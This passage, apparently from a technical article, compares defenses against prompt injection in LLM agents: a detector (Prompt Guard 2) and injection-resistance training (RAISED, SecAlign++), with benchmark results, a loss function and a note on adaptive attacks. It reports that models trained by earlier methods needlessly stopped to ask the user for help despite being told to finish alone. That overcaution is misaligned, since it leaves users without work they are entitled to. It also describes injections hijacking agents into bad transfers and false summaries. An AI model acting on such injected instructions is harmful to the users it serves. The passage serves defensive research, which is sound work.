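How much a detector helps a company depends on the company's other controls. Suppose an agent follows 2% of injections, a fixed list of suppliers blocks 95% of the resulting transfers, and a detector stops 80% of the injections that would have worked. If these rates are independent, then for every 10,000 injections, adding the detector reduces hijacks from 200 to 40 and bad transfers from 10 to 2. The detector prevents 8 bad transfers, compared with 160 if there were no list. The list doesn't stop false summaries, so the detector remains just as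 useful against those.

### Filtering the text or training the agent

A company that controls its model's weights can train the agent to ignore injections. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) compared this training with filtering tool outputs through Prompt Guard 2, using AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the test environment in which some third-party instructions are legitimate. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 12B, a small open model. SecAlign++ is a later version of the SecAlign training method.

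| Defense | AgentDojo, tasks without attack | AgentDojo, tasks under attack | AgentDojo, ASR | AgentDyn, tasks under attack | AgentDyn, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

Prompt Guard 2 didn't reduce task completion on AgentDojo when there was no attack, which agrees with Liu's finding that it raises almost no false alarms on records without attacks. It did reduce task completion when it correctly flagged an attack, probably because filtering out the poisoned tool output also removed information that the agent needed for the user's task.

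Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition of an attack also affected its results on InjecAgent in the study. With an agent running on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, the detector cut the attack success rate from 33.7% to 0.2% when a stock override phrase came before the injection, but only from 26.7% to 24.7% for injections without the phrase.

RAISED trains a model to respond to a poisoned tool output as the original model would have responded to the clean one. The original model first invents tasks, solves them and writes injections for some of the tool outputs. A copy then learns by minimizing this loss:

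loss = Σ over tokens *i* of D_KL( q_i ‖ p( · | h′_i ) )

q_i is the original model's probability distribution for the next token after it reads the clean history. p is the trained copy's distribution, and h′_i is either the same clean history or a version with an injection added. D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they match.

Many of the invented tasks require the agent to act on something in a tool output, such as a verification code. Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained with earlier methods could treat such a step as a false alarm, stopping to ask the user for help even when the user had told them to finish alone.

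The comparison favors training, but it covers only one detector and one way of responding to its alarms. Another detector, PromptArmor, raised task completion under attack in its own AgentDojo tests. The RAISED study also fixed all its attacks in advance, so the 1% attack success rate may not hold against an attacker who adapts to the trained model.

Dhouib and colleagues didn't report combining RAISED with a detector. With a stronger open model, Qwen3.8 27B, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 5.8% of the time before training and 0.9% after, so adding a detector could have stopped at most about one more of these fixed attacks per hundred. It might prevent more against an adaptive attacker, such as the one that succeeded in 91% of its attempts on Opus 5.
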